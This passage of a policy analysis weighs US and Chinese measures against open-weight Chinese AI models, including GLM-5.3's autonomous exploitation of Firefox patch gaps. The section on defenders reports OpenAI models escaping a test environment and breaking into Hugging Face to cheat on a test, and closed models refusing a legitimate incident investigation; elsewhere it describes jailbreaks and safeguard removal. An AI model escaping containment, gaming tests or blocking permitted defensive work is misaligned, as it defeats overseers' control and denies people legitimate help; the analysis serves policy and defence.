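| Trade blacklist (Entity List) | Needs a licence for American technology | Uncertainty about working with the developer | Pressure to choose another model | People who already have the weights |
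| Sanctions | Loses American customers and partners | Cannot sign agreements with the developer | Cannot buy its services | People who never deal with the developer |
| Ban on cloud companies working with the developer | Loses American servers and sales channels | Lose a customer or supplier | Fewer places to rent the model | Foreign clouds and private servers |
| Ban on hosting the model | Loses American distribution | Must remove the model | Must switch models or run their own copy | Foreign hosts and private copies |
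| Liability for hosts | Little direct effect | Must guarantee security or stop hosting | Fewer hosts and probably higher prices | Foreign hosts and private copies |
| Procurement rules | Loses government work | Must comply when serving agencies | Contractors must comply | The rest of the market |
| Official warning | Damage to its reputation | No legal duty | No legal duty | Anyone willing to ignore it |

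The Entity List restricts exports to a company, so it does little to stop Americans from using what the company has already published. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the list under the name Zhipu, and Z.ai still released GLM-5.3 afterward. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, two American coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated the company's models. A listing might slow a developer by making chips harder to get, but that would affect only later models.

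Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. If sanctions prohibited that agreement, a large American host could not legally offer the model. Someone running it on their own servers needs no such agreement and might never deal with Moonshot.

The Commerce Department could also use its powers over information technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used them to ban the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus maker, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it restricted a whole category of products, connected cars with Chinese or Russian technology. The department could likewise ban the models of a named company, such as Moonshot or Z.ai, or define which Chinese models Americans may not host and for what uses.

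Any such rule would have to define when a model counts as Chinese. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how a ban would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, to a startup that improves one, or to the improved version once someone hosts it in Europe. These cases are already common. Prime Intellect and Nous Research have both built American models by further training Chinese ones.

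None of these measures would do much against a criminal who already has the model, such as a foreign gang that uses GLM-5.3 to break into American hospitals. The measures are better at protecting the people and companies that use the model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has found that Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions on history and territory. These models are also unusually vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The security company CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive prompts made DeepSeek's R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with serious security flaws. A hosting ban would reduce these risks.

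Testing would help with both kinds of risk, because businesses would learn what they are using and defenders would learn what attackers can do. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the government test Chinese models, publish the results and develop voluntary standards for companies, which government contracts could later make compulsory. The article estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI a solid testing programme. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* goes further and suggests that any model, Chinese or American, should have to pass safety tests before it enters the market. That rule would cover hosts and sellers, but a private user could still download a model that had failed.

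### China's draft export controls

The strongest open models come from China, so Beijing can restrict their successors much more effectively than Washington can. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list. According to the commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), 23 of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until November 15.

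Under China's technology export controls, developers do not need permission for technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases are not exempt, but they qualify for a simplified licence. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports the commerce ministry's explanation that approval would come almost as soon as a company applied.

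| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Using technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishing a new open-source model that uses listed technology | Simplified, nearly automatic licence |
| Selling access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Installing a restricted model on servers abroad | Covered, with a simplified licence for some lower-risk cases |
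| Exporting AI technology for generating malicious code | Banned |
| Exporting AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities | Restricted |

A model's training data could also make it subject to the draft rules. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), the draft would ban the export of large models trained on what China classifies as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

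Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries prepare the final version. They must state the recipient, the country and the intended use, which is difficult for open weights because the developer does not know who will download them. In October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained the right to release models as open source and license them abroad. Neither company had confirmed this when Reuters asked.

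For now, the draft encourages open releases. But Beijing could stop granting the nearly automatic licences, or delay one for a particular model. Licensing would give it a routine opportunity to stop a model just before publication, the last point at which intervention works.

The most important part of the draft rules will probably be how they treat general models that happen to be good at hacking. GLM-5.3 would be exempt because it was already public when the draft appeared, but a successor with the same abilities might count as restricted technology for finding vulnerabilities. This gives Chinese developers a reason to remove hacking data from training, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, though the draft may not have been Moonshot's reason.

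Foreign businesses that build on Chinese models can keep the versions they have, but Bresnick warns that China could stop them from getting later ones.

### How much harm an open model can do

The attacks that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 against Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users, are good evidence of the danger. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a security fix is often visible in the code before users receive it. The attacks exploited this delay, known as the patch gap. Someone who studies the fix can work out what was wrong and attack everyone still waiting for the update.

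In the experiments by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 did this without human help, for about $1,000 per attack. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal saved login details. The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, taking 12 to 48 hours each time, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site linux.org.ru.

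The experiments show what a competent attacker could do with GLM-5.3, but not how many attackers have done it. They took place in a prepared environment, where the researchers gave the model information about the browser version and access to the code changes. Each attack also needed a flaw that nobody had made public, which the model found again every time. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on October 27. The attempt on Google Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed, although a stronger model might succeed.

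The safeguards on open models offer little protection. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their tests, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. According to Uren, research published in May 2026 showed that people can quickly and easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

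What a determined user can do with a model depends more on its underlying ability than on its refusals. That ability varies widely between models. Kimi K3, for example, did well on general benchmarks but poorly in government tests of hacking. GLM-5.3 was much stronger at hacking, partly because Z.ai had trained it to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed those two models on a test of exploiting real flaws.

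### How open models help defenders

In July 2026, some OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open weights, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff needed an AI to read the attackers' commands. The closed models they tried blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigation from an attack, so the staff had to rely on an open model.

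The staff turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on their own hardware, so no sensitive data left the company. The model went through more than 17,000 recorded events, worked out the sequence of the attack and identified which login details the intruders had touched. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days.

This is one case, described by a company whose business depends on open models. But it does show a weakness of strict safeguards, because attackers and defenders often need to ask a model the same things. A closed developer can give trusted defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but it has to identify them before an emergency. A small company that no developer has vetted can use an open model immediately.

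The largest published gains for defenders have come from closed models with restricted access. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the change to better models and better ways of directing them and filtering out useless reports.

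Six months later, an open model could still break into six consecutive versions of Firefox, even though Mozilla had early access to the best available model and used it energetically. Mozilla's work may have made attacks harder, but it is impossible to tell by how much without comparing Firefox with and without the April fixes.

### Preventing spread or preparing for it

People who want to prevent dangerous abilities from spreading argue that a developer or government should decide before publication whether a model is too dangerous to release, because publication is irreversible. Hendrycks and colleagues would ban the release of models with expert virology skills, and Amodei also bases the decision on a model's capabilities.

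Preparation starts with assuming that others will soon reproduce any new ability. A few closed models usually have it first, and open models follow some months later. Society can use those months to repair software, train investigators and change its procedures. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview for this reason, and Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start before attackers got similar models. On the blog jyn.dev, a programmer praises this effort but argues that attacks are now so cheap and automated that someone could run them continuously.

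Schnapper-Casteras would regulate "conduct, not code". Governments would prosecute fraud, hacking and the theft of trade secrets, and leave publicly available weights alone. This avoids punishing the many people who use the models legitimately. But prosecution works poorly against attackers in countries that will not extradite them, and it comes after the harm, so governments would also need strong defences.

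The two approaches can support each other, because delaying the spread of an ability gives defenders more time to prepare. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it gave selected security partners access. But a restriction can waste that time if it also cuts off defenders, as the June order did to those using Mythos 5. The first of them regained access two weeks later. They could still use Anthropic's older models, which limited the damage.

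Much of this dispute stems from disagreement about whether restricting releases is feasible. If a few companies in two countries make nearly all the dangerous open models, their governments could jointly delay releases, which would give others more time to prepare. If developers elsewhere could soon build similar models, a ban would mainly affect who published first. Open-weight development in 2026 was closer to the first situation. In July, Uren expected both governments to end the regular release of highly capable open models soon. But Washington had backed away from a ban by August, and Beijing's draft made most releases easy to license.

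Preventing the spread of dangerous AI capabilities is easier to justify for biological weapons than for hacking, even to someone who prefers preparation in general, because biological defences take longer to put in place. A software fix can be copied to millions of computers in a day at almost no cost. Protection against an engineered disease may require vaccines, masks and better ventilation, which people have to manufacture and install. Developing such protections first, as Buterin proposes under the name defensive acceleration, is much harder to complete within a few months than a programme to fix browsers.

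### What a defender can do in four to seven months

The UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking in July 2026. In practice a defender has less time than that. They first have to get access to the closed model, then find and repair the flaws, and then wait for users to install the repairs. If L is the lag, the time to spare is:

time to spare = L − access − repair − installation

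The following cases use assumed times, in months, to show how much the answer depends on the defender.

| Defender | Access | Repair | Installation | To spare if L = 4 | To spare if L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker with early access, most users | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 5.75 |
| The same browser maker, slowest users | 0 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Software company without early access | 2 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
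| Maker of factory machines that need updating by hand | 2 | 3 | 12 | −13 | −10 |

The long installation time for the slowest users is realistic. To protect people who are slow to update, Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, which is about as long as the whole lag.

A well-prepared browser maker can fix many security bugs in this time. At its April 2026 rate, Mozilla would fix about 1,700 in four months and nearly 3,000 in seven. At its earlier rate of about 30 a month, fixing 1,700 would have taken more than four and a half years. Mozilla probably could not sustain the April rate, because the easiest flaws are found first, but even half that rate would be a large improvement.

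Smaller projects may have trouble using the time, because a model can find flaws faster than volunteers can check and repair them. In July, the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, and Uren thinks AI tools probably found them. Funding and staff for smaller projects would do at least as much good as access to a better model.

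Governments can also complete some work within the lag, if they publish it. American and British testers released their joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on July 23, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before it published the weights. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months, and a delay that long could use up the entire lag.

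GLM-5.3's weights came out in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Governments usually take longer than that to write new rules. China published its draft controls in October, when anyone could already have a copy of the weights. If a government waits until a closed model has demonstrated an ability before regulating it, the law will often come too late to affect the first open model with that ability. To act in time, governments would need to set up tests and the power to delay releases beforehand.

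Even a longer lag would not eliminate the patch gap, because developers keep writing code and publishing fixes. Mozilla released the six tested versions of Firefox about a week apart. If a fix became visible just after one release and GLM-5.3 took two days to turn it into an attack, the attacker would have roughly five days before the next release, and longer against users who delayed updating. Each new fix could give attackers the same opportunity.

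Mozilla and other developers can respond by delivering fixes as soon as they publish them, or by keeping the details hidden until users have the update. Hiding the details is difficult for open-source software because many people outside the company read and improve the code. Ament and colleagues also recommend not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws those fixes reveal. These changes would have to be permanent, since GLM-5.3 will remain available even if no developer ever publishes a better model.
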